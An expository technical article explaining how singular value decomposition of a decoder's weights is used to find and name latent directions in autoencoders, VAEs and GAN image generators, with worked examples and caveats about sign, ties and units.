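# Interpreting Latent Directions by Scaling the Singular Vectors of a Decoder's Weights

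## The procedure and the linear algebra behind it

Many neural networks that make images or other complicated outputs start from a short list of numbers called the latent code, written z. The decoder is the part of the network that turns z into an output. In an image generator, the decoder is the generator itself, which takes a few hundred numbers and returns a picture. The decoder learns how to use these numbers during training. Nobody assigns them meanings, and a single entry of z rarely controls a property people have a word for, such as an object's size or angle.

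Scaling the singular vectors of a decoder's weights is a way to look for meaningful latent directions after training. The method uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to split one weight matrix into independent channels, then moves the latent code along the input direction of each channel in turn. The user compares the outputs and names each direction after what changed, such as "size" or "angle". *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) applied the idea to image generators under the name SeFa. The decomposition is appealing because it needs only the weights, with no labelled examples or further training. However, it does not name the directions, and the algebra does not guarantee that a channel corresponds to a human concept.

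### Splitting a matrix into channels

A matrix W with m rows and d columns turns a list of d numbers into a list of m numbers. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, with the entries of one row as the weights. Every input number usually touches every output number, which makes the matrix hard to read entry by entry. The SVD rewrites it as a sum of simpler pieces:

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

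Each piece is a channel with an input direction v, an output direction u and a gain σ. The input direction is a right singular vector, a column of V, and lies in the space of latent codes. The output direction is a left singular vector, a column of U. Both vectors have length 1, and the gain is a singular value, which is never negative. The channel takes the dot product v·z, which measures how far the latent code z extends along v, multiplies it by σ and writes the result along u. All the v are perpendicular to one another, and so are all the u, so moving z along v₁ changes only the first channel's output, and Wv = σu for every channel. By convention, the channel with the largest gain comes first. In *Breaking Visual Conventions*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interpret the factors of text-to-image models in the same way, with V giving the input directions, U the output directions and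 Σ the gains.

Austin (2009), in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*, illustrates the 2×2 case with a square grid on the plane. Applying the matrix skews the grid at most orientations, but at some orientation the grid lines stay perpendicular. The sides of that grid's squares are v₁ and v₂, the sides of their images point along u₁ and u₂, and the two singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches the sides. For a shear, which moves the plane like a deck of cards sliding sideways, the grid has to turn by about 58.28 degrees, and the singular values are the golden ratio, 1.62, and its reciprocal, 0.62. The same matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse whose long half-axis is σ₁u₁.

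So v₁ is the unit vector that W stretches the most, and *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) defines σ₁ in just this way, as the maximum of ‖Wx‖ over all x of length 1. To find it, maximise ‖Wn‖² = nᵀWᵀWn subject to nᵀn = 1. Setting the derivative of nᵀWᵀWn − λ(nᵀn − 1) to zero gives

WᵀWn = λn,

so every candidate is an eigenvector of WᵀW, a vector that this matrix stretches without turning. At such a vector ‖Wn‖² equals λ. The maximum is therefore the largest eigenvalue, and σ₁ is its square root. The next singular vector solves the same problem among the directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on down the list. A direction with σ = 0 has no effect on the layer at all.

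### The procedure

1. Choose the matrix W that acts on the latent code. It normally belongs to a layer that computes y = Wz + b, where b is a fixed list of offsets.
2. Compute W = UΣVᵀ and take the right singular vectors, beginning with the largest σ.
3. Pick a latent code z and form z + αv for several step sizes α, negative as well as positive, in equal steps.
4. Decode each of these codes. The series of outputs is a traversal.
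5. Compare the outputs, noting what changes and what stays put, and repeat from other starting codes.
6. Name the direction after the change.

The SVD works only on a flat matrix, but convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, store their weights as a four-dimensional block. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Robb, Chu and colleagues, 2020) flattens each block so that the rows stand for filter positions and input channels and the columns for output channels. This puts the input directions in U, the matrix of left singular vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), an analysis of the image-and-caption model CLIP, also has left singular vectors on the input side and right ones on the output side. Transposing the matrix swaps the two sides without changing the mathematics, so a reader who assumes that the right singular vectors are always the input directions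 may move along the wrong vectors.

The step size α is meaningful only relative to the scale of the vectors it is applied to. If the latent codes come from a standard normal distribution, then v·z also has a standard normal distribution for any unit vector v, and a step of α = 3 moves an average code to a value that only about one random code in 740 would exceed. Inside other networks, the scale has to be measured. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of language models, reports a typical signal length of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, where it uses pushes of up to 1,000, compared with 772 and 400 in a Gemma model and 35 and 10 in a Llama model. A push of 10, the strongest used for Llama, would be less than one per cent of the typical signal length in Qwen.

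Comparing outputs is the laborious part. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) criticizes earlier unsupervised methods because users must inspect every direction to learn whether it is useful and what it does. An attribute predictor, a separately trained model that scores a feature such as pose or age, can replace this inspection for features chosen in advance. For language models, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a pipeline that automates the comparison. It adds a unit vector times α to the model's internal signal, collects answers with and without the push, and has a second language model infer from the differences which concept the vector carries. The pipeline defines weak, intermediate and strong pushes but names the concept only at intermediate strength, so the name may not fit at the other two.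 The steering-grids study adds a control worth copying. It pushes equally hard along an unrelated direction to test whether the change is specific to the chosen direction or would result from any push of that size.

### A bar with a size and an angle

A made-up decoder, small enough to check by hand, shows how a naming can go wrong. The latent code has two numbers, and the decoder draws a bar. The first entry of Wz is the natural logarithm of the bar's length (its log-size), the second is its angle in radians, and

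W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]].

Here WᵀW = [[10, 6], [6, 10]], with eigenvalues 16 and 4. The singular values are therefore 4 and 2, with v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Because this W is symmetric and both its eigenvalues are positive, each u equals its v. A unit step along v₁ adds 4/√2 = 2.83 to both the log-size and the angle, which makes the bar 17 times as long and turns it by 162 degrees. Because this step is so large, the traversals below use smaller ones, starting from a flat bar of length 1.

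| α | Length and angle along v₁ | Length and angle along v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.24, −81° | 0.49, +41° |
| −0.25 | 0.49, −41° | 0.70, +20° |
| 0 | 1.00, 0° | 1.00, 0° |
| +0.25 | 2.03, +41° | 1.42, −20° |
| +0.50 | 4.11, +81° | 2.03, −41° |

The strongest direction, v₁, is entangled, meaning that several features of the output change together along it. In this case, the bar's length and angle both change, much as age and eyeglasses both changed along a single direction that Shen and Zhou found in a face generator. Someone who measured only length would see the bars grow smoothly and call v₁ "size", though measuring only angle would give equally good evidence for calling it "angle".

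This decoder does have directions that change only one feature at a time. A unit step along (3, −1)/√10 adds 2.53 to the log-size without changing the angle, and a unit step along (−1, 3)/√10 adds 2.53 to the angle without changing the log-size. The SVD cannot return this pair because singular vectors are always perpendicular and these two directions are 127 degrees apart.

If W is instead diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A unit step along the first adds 3 to the log-size and leaves the angle alone, and a unit step along the second turns the bar without lengthening it, so this time both names are right. The procedure was the same in both cases, and the singular values (4 and 2 before, 3 and 1 now) don't show in which case the names are right. The left singular vectors would show this here, but only because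 the example fixes in advance what each entry of Wz means. In a trained decoder those entries have no labels, so checking the names requires measuring more than one feature of the outputs.

### Three operations that go by the name of scaling

The procedure above adds a multiple of v to the latent code. Researchers also use "scaling a direction" to mean multiplying an existing quantity, which can give completely different results.

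Adding a step replaces z with z + αv. The layer then gives

W(z + αv) = Wz + ασu.

The shift ασu does not contain z, so every code gets the same shift at this layer.

Amplifying the component multiplies the part of z that lies along v by a factor g and leaves the rest alone. The new code is z + (g − 1)(v·z)v, and the layer gives

Wz + (g − 1)(v·z)σu.

Amplifying the gain leaves z unchanged and multiplies σ by g inside the matrix, which becomes W + (g − 1)σuvᵀ. Multiplying z by this matrix gives Wz + (g − 1)σ(v·z)u, the same output as amplifying the component. Neither operation changes the output for a code with v·z = 0.

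Adding a step along v₁ has a different effect from amplifying a code's component along v₁. Under the first decoder, bars with codes (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) have log-sizes of 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2. Adding 0.25v₁ raises all three log-sizes by 0.71. Doubling the component along v₁ instead makes the first bar grow (from 0.4 to 0.8) and the second shrink (from −0.4 to −0.8), and leaves the third at 0.2. Similarly, raising a screen's brightness makes every pixel lighter, while raising its contrast pushes light and dark further apart. A name such as "makes the bar longer" can therefore fit an added step, but the most that can be true of amplification is that it "exaggerates whatever the bar already has".

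*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists adding a vector as the most popular way to steer a language model, and distinguishes it from methods that scale the signal along the relevant directions without completely overwriting the others. The method in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) multiplies whole internal vectors by scalars, which changes only their length and sign. Scaling a few of these vectors often flipped a model's prediction between a right and a wrong answer, and required far fewer parameters than adding vectors does.

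Amplifying the gain suits questions about the network as a whole, since the altered matrix applies to every code. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) multiplies one singular value by a constant and rebuilds the weight matrix from all its channels. Robb and colleagues magnified the three largest singular values in several layers of the face generator StyleGAN2. Age, skin tone and head pose changed in one layer, and the height, size and width of the face changed in another. They chose these labels by looking at example pictures and did not measure how much else changed. They mainly used the method to retrain the singular values on as few as five to a hundred new pictures while holding U and V fixed. They stress that this changes the whole range of images a generator can make, whereas moving a latent code changes only one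 image. Feng and colleagues depart further from the naming procedure by randomly perturbing all the gains of a matrix and also mixing its singular vectors, with the aim of producing more inventive pictures.

Amplifying the component of z has the same effect as amplifying the gain when one matrix acts once on z. Some generators feed the latent code into many layers, so changing z affects all of them, while changing σ affects only the layer whose matrix it belongs to. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every time step, so a changed gain acts at each step.

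### Signs and ties

If v and u form a channel, so do −v and −u, because the minus signs cancel in the product uvᵀ. When the nonzero singular values are all different, their vectors are unique except for this choice of sign, as *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* proves. The sign that software returns is therefore meaningless. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, ran two standard MATLAB routines on one small matrix and got opposite signs for the first three pairs of vectors. They also computed singular vectors of face photographs, drawing 200 of 265 pictures at random each time. From one run to the next, the second vector, and occasionally the third, changed sign and appeared as a photographic negative of itself.

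A direction can therefore be labelled "size" but not "larger", because the computation chooses the sign of v arbitrarily, and positive α may either lengthen or shorten the bar until someone fixes a convention. Bro and colleagues propose choosing each vector's sign so that it points the same way as most of the data. For a decoder, it is simpler to look at the traversal and replace v with −v if the bars shrink as α increases. The sign matters only when adding a step along v. Amplification gives the same result for v and −v because v appears twice in the formula.

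Equal singular values cause a worse problem. For W = diag(3, 3), any two perpendicular directions are valid singular vectors. *σ-PCA* (2023) describes this freedom of rotation alongside the freedom of sign. Nearly equal values are hardly better. The singular vectors of diag(3.01, 3) are the axes, so the procedure separates "size" from "angle". Those of [[3, 0.01], [0.01, 3]] are the diagonals, so each mixes the two, even though both decoders draw almost the same bar for any ordinary code. When neighbouring singular values are close, the name given to a direction may depend more on the third digit of a weight than on anything the network has learned.

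### The largest change in the layer

The only guarantee about v₁ is that no other unit step moves the layer's output y further, and that distance depends on the units of y. Suppose the bar decoder measured its angle in degrees, with the second row of W 57.3 times larger and the drawing step adapted to match. Every code would produce the same picture as before. But v₂ would change from a mixture to almost exactly (3, −1)/√10, the direction that changes size alone, while v₁ would remain a mixture. Trained networks have no natural units for y, so the singular vectors depend on whatever units training produced.

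A direction's visible effect depends just as much on the later layers. If the decoder drew a plain disc instead of a bar, turning it would be invisible, and v₁ and v₂ would both look like "size" despite being perpendicular. A direction with a huge σ may have no visible effect because later layers discard the change it produces, while one with a small σ may flip a feature that every viewer notices. Shen and Zhou argue that the first layer of a generator already filters out negligible directions and highlights the critical ones. That claim is about what training does to generators, and it needs to be tested by experiment because it does not follow from the decomposition.

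Data analysts often treat the largest singular values as the most important. Austin decomposes a noisy scan of a simple 15 × 25 image and finds three singular values of 3 or more, with the rest at 0.21 or below; dropping the rest removes much of the noise. This works because the matrix is the image itself, so its largest components are the main parts of the picture. The rule can mislead even when the matrix holds data rather than weights. Murata and Hotta (2026), in *SVD-ViT*, decompose the internal feature maps of an image classifier and warn that a busy background can dominate the leading components, while the small details that distinguish two bird species may appear in lower ones. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) also starts from internal signals, but it ranks the directions by how strongly the model's final output responds to a small move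 along each, instead of by singular value.

The same repair can be applied to decoders by taking the SVD of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each part of the output with respect to each latent number, as *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) does for an image generator. This accounts for the later layers, but the largest change in the pixels can still be a mixture of features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves that singular vectors approximately align with single features in a simple model of attention when the features overlap little enough. The bar decoder with W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] does not meet a condition of this kind, because its pure "size" and "angle" directions are far from perpendicular.

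## Handwritten digits: linear autoencoders, where the answer is known

Most trained decoders have no list of correct directions against which to check a name. Linear autoencoders are a useful exception because, although they learn their weights from data, we can use classical statistics to work out in advance which directions they should find. We can then compare their singular vectors with those directions.

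### The network and the directions it should find

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a short latent code. The encoder W₁ turns an image x into a code z = W₁x, and the decoder W₂ turns the code back into an image W₂z. The autoencoder is linear when both steps are plain matrix multiplications. Training adjusts the two matrices to minimise the total squared error

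‖X − W₂W₁X‖²,

where each column of X is one image with the average image subtracted.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The first principal component, p₁, is the unit vector along which the points have the greatest variance, p₂ is the unit vector with the greatest variance among those perpendicular to p₁, and so on. These vectors are also the left singular vectors of X. The corresponding singular values, written s₁, s₂ and so on to distinguish them from the decoder's gains, measure how far the data spread along each vector.

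Keeping an image's coordinates along p₁ to p_k gives the smallest squared error of any linear way to compress it to k numbers. A perfectly trained linear autoencoder therefore reconstructs each image as its projection onto the space that these k components span. Its codes can still look quite different from PCA's. PCA's coordinates are uncorrelated and ordered from most to least variance, and the first five of sixteen are the same as when PCA computes only five. The autoencoder's latent numbers need not have any of these properties.

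### Plaut's experiment

In *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, Plaut (2018) trained a linear autoencoder on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the latent code had 16 numbers. A linear decoder has no later layers, so the shift ασu is added directly to the reconstruction. Each left singular vector u is therefore a picture, and the traversal adds more and more of it. Each column of W₂ is also a picture, showing what a single latent number adds.

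Plaut displayed the columns of W₂ and its left singular vectors next to the first 16 principal components. The columns looked nothing like the components. The singular vectors were approximately equal to the components, except that seven of the 16 had the opposite sign and so appeared as photographic negatives. The digits' coordinates along the singular vectors were uncorrelated and had variances that decreased from the first to the last, as in PCA, whereas the coordinates along the columns of W₂ had neither property.

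He repeated the procedure on 11,788 colour photographs of birds, each made up of 196,608 numbers, using a 36-dimensional code. This data set was too large for the direct comparison, so he checked that the coordinates were roughly uncorrelated and in descending order of variance. That is weaker evidence, since the coordinates could pass the check even if the network had learned the wrong 36-dimensional space.

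The left singular vectors of W₂ are not always the principal components, even when W₂ minimises the squared error. Plaut hypothesised that they were, and an earlier version of his paper contained an incorrect proof. The reason the hypothesis fails matters for every decoder whose singular vectors someone tries to interpret.

### Squared error fixes only the subspace

Take any invertible k × k matrix C, replace the decoder with W₂C and replace the encoder with C⁻¹W₁. Since

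W₂C · C⁻¹W₁ = W₂W₁,

every reconstruction stays the same, and so does the error. *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) puts it this way: the best overall mapping is unique, but its split into an encoder and a decoder is not.

The singular vectors depend only on the decoder, so they change with C. Suppose the code has two numbers and an ideal decoder has columns p₁ and p₂. Multiplying this decoder by C = [[3, 1], [1, 3]], the matrix from the bar decoder, gives a decoder whose left singular vectors are (p₁ + p₂)/√2 and (p₁ − p₂)/√2, with gains of 4 and 2. Each direction is now an equal blend of two principal components, although the autoencoder works exactly as well as before. Squared error determines only the plane, so with other choices of C, any two perpendicular directions in that plane can become the singular vectors.

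Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, report that Plaut's result surprised them until they read his code. The digits came out right because he had trained the network with a weight penalty, a common extra term that discourages large weights. His paper mentions the penalty in one sentence, as something that helped training. Plaut retracted the theorem after they wrote to him.

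### What a weight penalty adds

The penalty adds λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) to the error, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights in a matrix and λ sets the strength. With a single latent number and encoder and decoder weights of equal size, multiplying the decoder by c and dividing the encoder by c makes the penalty proportional to c² + 1/c², which is smallest at c = 1. In general, when the penalty is at its minimum, any C that stretches or shears the latent space increases it, while a rotation or reflection leaves it unchanged.

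Kunin and colleagues prove that the encoder then becomes the transpose of the decoder, and that the decoder at the minimum has the form

W₂ = PDOᵀ.

The columns of P are the principal components, O is an arbitrary rotation or reflection, and D is a diagonal matrix with entries dᵢ = √(1 − λ/sᵢ²). Components with sᵢ² below λ drop out. This expression is already an SVD, with the principal components as its left singular vectors and the columns of O as its right singular vectors.

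The formula also explains why the columns of W₂ looked so unlike the components. The loss is the same for every O, so the latent numbers mix the components, and the mixture may differ between training runs. Moving the code along the i-th column of O still adds exactly pᵢ to the picture. Here the singular vectors of the weights recover directions that no individual latent number represents, as the method is meant to do.

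Kunin and colleagues trained three autoencoders with nine latent numbers on MNIST's 10,000 test images, one with no penalty, one with a penalty on the product W₂W₁, and one with separate penalties on the two matrices. Only the separate penalties gave a decoder whose left singular vectors matched the principal components up to sign. A penalty on the product cannot single out these vectors because the product is the same for every C.

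### Nearly equal gains and slow training

As λ shrinks, the gains dᵢ all approach 1, so they get closer together. In a synthetic test with λ = 10, Kunin and colleagues used data whose singular values ran from 20 down to 1, and a code of ten numbers. Across the ten components that a code of this size keeps, sᵢ² falls from 400 to 121, but the decoder gains calculated from the formula fall only from 0.987 to 0.958. The two largest gains are 0.98742 and 0.98605.

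Gains this close make the singular vectors fragile, as 3.01 and 3 did in the bar decoder, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. Take a 2×2 matrix with gains a and b on its diagonal and add a small error e to both off-diagonal entries. Its singular vectors turn by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2e/(a − b).

With the two gains above, an error of 0.0007 turns both vectors by about 23 degrees. If the gains were 4 and 2, the same error would turn them by 0.02 degrees. The plane they span hardly moves in either case. When two gains are nearly equal, the plane is therefore reliable, but the two directions within it are not reliable enough to name separately. An orthogonal weight matrix is the extreme case because all its gains equal 1, which matters for image generators whose training pushes weights towards orthogonality.

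The data can also have ties. If two components have equal variance, PCA has no single answer, and Kunin and colleagues assume in their theorems that this does not happen. In their synthetic test, the variances were distinct, and the singular vectors of the product W₂W₁, trained with separate penalties, matched the principal components after 4,000 passes through the data. Long, careful training can therefore overcome the near-tie, at least with ten latent numbers.

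In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) studied how long training takes. They penalised each latent number by a different amount, which removes the free rotation O. The latent number with the lightest penalty then corresponds to the component with the most variance, the next lightest to the second, and so on. The columns of W₂ become the principal components in order, without an SVD. With equal penalties, the columns never lined up with the principal components, as expected from the formula.

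Even with unequal penalties, the network found the right subspace quickly but then rotated towards the right axes very slowly. Bao and colleagues compare the loss to a narrow, nearly circular valley, where the weights drop quickly down the steep walls but move slowly along the almost flat floor. They show that this imbalance gets worse as the latent code gets longer. On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions, networks with longer codes failed to get within 0.3 of alignment (on a scale where 0 is perfect) in 50,000 passes. The training error barely reflects this misalignment, so a flat learning curve is poor evidence that the directions have settled.

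Their measurements concern the columns of W₂ rather than its singular vectors, so the timings do not apply directly to Plaut's procedure. They also point out that once the network has found the subspace, an SVD of the data's coordinates within it gives the correct directions immediately. But this shortcut requires the data, which decomposing the weights was meant to avoid.

### One function, many sets of singular vectors

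The matrix C changes the latent side of the decoder. In a decoder with several layers, the output side of each matrix can be changed just as freely. Suppose a layer computes y = Wz + b, applies an activation function to each entry of y, and multiplies the result by a second matrix M. Doubling one row of W and its offset in b doubles one entry of y. Halving the matching column of M then keeps the picture the same.

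Doing this to the bar decoder turns W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] into [[6, 2], [1, 3]], with the next layer halving the first entry before it draws the bar. Now

WᵀW = [[37, 15], [15, 13]],

and the top right singular vector makes an angle θ with the first latent axis, where tan 2θ = 30/(37 − 13) = 1.25. That gives θ = 25.7 degrees, compared with 45 degrees before. Every code still draws the same bar. But a step of 0.25 along v₂, which used to make the bar 42 per cent longer while turning it by 20 degrees, now makes it only 10 per cent longer while turning it by 33 degrees. An observer would probably have called the old v₂ a mixture and would be tempted to call the new one "angle". Multiplying the row by ever larger factors brings v₂ as close as one likes to the direction that changes the angle alone.

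The change from radians to degrees in the previous section was a rescaling of the same kind. Scaling by a factor c can be compensated exactly whenever the activation function φ satisfies φ(cy) = cφ(y). In a linear layer, c can be any number except zero. With ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, c must be positive, because a negative factor would switch off the units that were on. With a function that flattens out for large inputs, such as tanh, only a change of sign can be compensated exactly.

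If there is no nonlinearity between W and M, the weights are even less constrained, because replacing W with AW and M with MA⁻¹ leaves their combined effect unchanged for any invertible matrix A. When W is square and invertible, AW can be any invertible matrix, so its singular vectors can be any set of perpendicular directions.

With a penalty on the weights of both layers, a row can no longer be rescaled freely. Scaling it by c makes the penalty c² times the squared length of the row plus 1/c² times the squared length of the column, which is smallest at one positive value of c. Training therefore does fix the units of y, but it fixes them by making the weights small, which gives no reason to expect "size" and "angle" to be separated.

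Many generators draw their codes from a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal, which restricts the latent side in a similar way. The only linear changes of code that preserve a standard normal distribution are rotations and reflections. These don't harm the procedure, because the right singular vectors transform with the codes and the traversals produce the same images. However, a fixed latent distribution doesn't prevent the rows from being rescaled.

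The rows of W are determined when W outputs the image itself, because no later layer can undo a change to them. Probabilistic PCA is such a model. It draws z from a standard normal distribution, computes Wz plus the average image, and adds noise of equal variance ν to every pixel. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that, in the best-fitting model, the left singular vectors of W are the principal components, and each gain is the square root of the difference between the variance along that component and ν. These gains reflect the spread of the data instead of clustering just below 1. But a generator's first weight matrix, which Shen and Zhou decompose, usually has many layers after it that could undo a change.

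### Why variational autoencoders line up their axes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the code during training. For each image, the encoder returns a mean and a noise level for every latent number, and the decoder must reconstruct the image from the noisy code. The loss also includes a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution and is larger when the noise is low. In the β-VAE, a common variant, this penalty has an adjustable weight β.

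Researchers had noticed that individual latent numbers in these networks often correspond to recognisable features. This was puzzling because rotating the latent space does not change the idealised objective. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) traces the effect to the standard encoder, which adds independent noise to each latent number for computational convenience. The noise therefore has preferred axes, although the rest of the objective has none.

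Their worked example uses a linear decoder that sends (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). Noise with variances τₓ² and τᵧ² in the two latent numbers causes an expected squared error of

50τₓ² + 3τᵧ²,

where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the decoder's columns. The penalty effectively fixes the product τₓτᵧ. The best policy is to keep x precise and let y be noisy, which brings the error down to 24.5 in units set by that product. If the latent space rotates by 45 degrees and the decoder adjusts to match, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5. The two numbers now matter almost equally, precision spent on one is no longer a bargain, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4.

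In general, the smallest error depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latent space does not change the decoder's singular values, and the product of the column lengths is never less than the product of those singular values. The two products are equal only when the columns are perpendicular. WᵀW is then diagonal, and if the columns also differ in length, the right singular vectors are the latent axes. For a nonlinear decoder, the same reasoning applies to the Jacobian at each code, so changing one latent number at a time should resemble a traversal along a singular vector.

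Rolínek and colleagues tested this by computing the SVD of the Jacobian at each data point and measuring how far the right singular vectors were from the latent axes. A distance of 0 means they coincide. dSprites is a set of simple synthetic shapes.

| Decoder | dSprites | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 | not reported |
| VAE | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise allowed | 1.73 | 1.93 |
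| Random decoder | 1.86 | 2.11 |

The row with correlated noise is the most informative. It removes the suspected cause while keeping the rest of the β-VAE, and most of the alignment on dSprites disappears. On MNIST, even the ordinary VAE's alignment is closer to that of a random decoder than to perfect alignment. For real handwriting, alignment is therefore only a tendency, and the SVD is still needed.

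Perpendicularity also doesn't determine which directions the decoder's columns take. For linear VAEs, Lucas and colleagues prove that the columns at the best solution are scaled principal components, provided that the components' variances differ. No comparable theorem covers the nonlinear case.

Alignment with singular vectors also doesn't mean alignment with human features. If a VAE had to learn the bar decoder, with its error measured in log-size and radians, the mechanism would favour rotating the code until its axes lay along v₁ and v₂, which both mix size with angle.

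Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed that this can happen with images. They suspected that VAEs found the "right" features in standard tests because those features happened to line up with the main sources of variation in the images. To check, they trained several β-VAEs on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with known features such as object shape and colour, and picked the one that separated the features best and the one that mixed them most. They then trained another network to make small changes to the images that made them easier for the mixing model to reconstruct and harder for the separating one. These changes did not alter the features of any scene.

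The score used by Zietlow and colleagues measures how much more information about a feature the best latent number contains than the second-best. For new β-VAEs, it fell from 0.60 on the original images to 0.09 on the altered ones. Random noise of the same maximum size left it at 0.66, so the structure of the changes caused the drop. A non-VAE method that relies on how scenes change over time scored 0.44 before and 0.47 after, which shows that the features could still be found in the altered images. On dSprites, the β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07, but noise alone lowered it to 0.14, so that result is less clear-cut. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real photographs have the convenient structure of the original test images.

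### A principal component is not yet a concept

Plaut compared his 16 pictures with the principal components, but did not name any of the pictures. The match shows that the procedure can recover a direction defined by variance. It does not show that a name like "slant" or "stroke thickness" fits that direction, and there are good reasons to doubt that such names fit even when the match is perfect.

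A linear decoder can only add or subtract a fixed picture along each latent direction. Moving a pen stroke to the right means removing ink in one place and adding it in another, and both places change as the stroke moves. A fixed picture can do this only over a very short distance. Principal components also have to be perpendicular, and they are ranked by the total amount of pixel variation. A short bar that turns a 1 into a 7 may therefore rank below a difference in how hard people pressed the pen.

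*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that does not affect the covariances PCA relies on. A linear autoencoder learns nothing about this direction, however much data it is trained on, while a nonlinear one can find it. But nonlinear autoencoders lack the known answer that linear ones have. According to *PCAE* (2026), the penalties and modified losses that recover the principal components exactly in a linear autoencoder do not extend to nonlinear ones.

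## Faces, cars and rooms: decomposing the weights of image generators

We can predict a linear autoencoder's directions from the principal components, but an image generator has many nonlinear layers after its first weight matrix, so no simple calculation predicts how a singular vector will change the picture. Shen and Zhou therefore had to test their method, SeFa (short for semantic factorization), by looking at pictures and scoring them.

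This research used generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading way to make realistic synthetic photographs. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random latent codes into images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish these images from real ones. After training, the generator works without the discriminator, and its latent code can be moved in any direction.

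### What SeFa maximises

The method starts from the first layer that acts on the latent code, y = Wz + b. (Shen and Zhou write A for W.) To find k important directions n₁ to n_k, they maximise

‖Wn₁‖² + ‖Wn₂‖² + … + ‖Wn_k‖²

while holding each nᵢ to length 1. For a single direction, this is the problem that defines v₁, and the same calculation makes every candidate an eigenvector of WᵀW. Shen and Zhou take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the first k right singular vectors of W.

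As written, the objective is largest when all k directions are copies of v₁. For the bar decoder with W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]], two copies of v₁ score 16 + 16 = 32, while v₁ and v₂ together score only 16 + 4 = 20. Shen and Zhou choose different eigenvectors so that the directions are distinguishable, which is sensible, but it means that they impose perpendicularity rather than derive it from the objective.

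In an earlier version of their paper, Shen and Zhou connect this algebra to images by explicitly assuming that a large change in y causes a large change in the image. They also argue that the features should be disentangled, because the directions are perpendicular to one another and so are the changes they cause in y. The bar decoder is a counterexample, because its v's are perpendicular to one another, as are its u's, yet both of its directions mix length with angle.

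In the same version, Shen and Zhou mention that they divide each row of W by its length before decomposing it. Rescaling a row then makes no difference, so [[3, 1], [1, 3]] and [[6, 2], [1, 3]], which draw the same bars, become the same matrix. ‖Wn‖² becomes the sum of the squared cosines between n and the rows, and the top direction is the one best aligned with the rows overall. However, a row of tiny weights now counts as much as a row of large ones. For example, the SVD of diag(3, 1) correctly separates size from angle, but normalising the rows gives diag(1, 1), for which any two perpendicular directions are equally valid. Normalising therefore makes the result independent of the units of y, but no more likely to match features that people recognise.

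### Which matrix to decompose

PGGAN, a face generator, uses one fully connected layer to turn its latent code into a small grid of features, which convolutional layers then build up into a picture. SeFa decomposes the weights of that first layer.

StyleGAN needs more care. A network of eight layers first turns z into an intermediate code, usually written w. Each convolutional layer then has its own matrix that turns w into a "style", a list of numbers that sets the mean and variance of the layer's feature channels. SeFa treats w as the latent code and stacks the matrices of the chosen layers on top of one another. For a stack of W₁, W₂ and so on,

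WᵀW = W₁ᵀW₁ + W₂ᵀW₂ + …,

so the top direction is the one with the largest total effect on those layers. A user can stack all of them or only a few. StyleGAN2, its successor, gets the same treatment.

BigGAN makes images of a requested category, such as magpies. It feeds the latent code into every layer, so Shen and Zhou combine the layers' weight matrices, leaving out the columns that multiply the category rather than the latent code. The decomposition takes less than a second for any of these generators.

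### Rotation, shape and colour

In car images from StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou interpreted the directions from the bottom layers (those nearest where the latent code enters) as rotation, the middle layers as shape, and the top layers as colour. Other subjects followed a similar order. The three groups changed pose, eye size and line style in anime faces, and vertical position, shape and wall colour in churches. In bedrooms made by StyleGAN2, one direction changed the layout. BigGAN's zoom and rotation directions worked on several categories of object.

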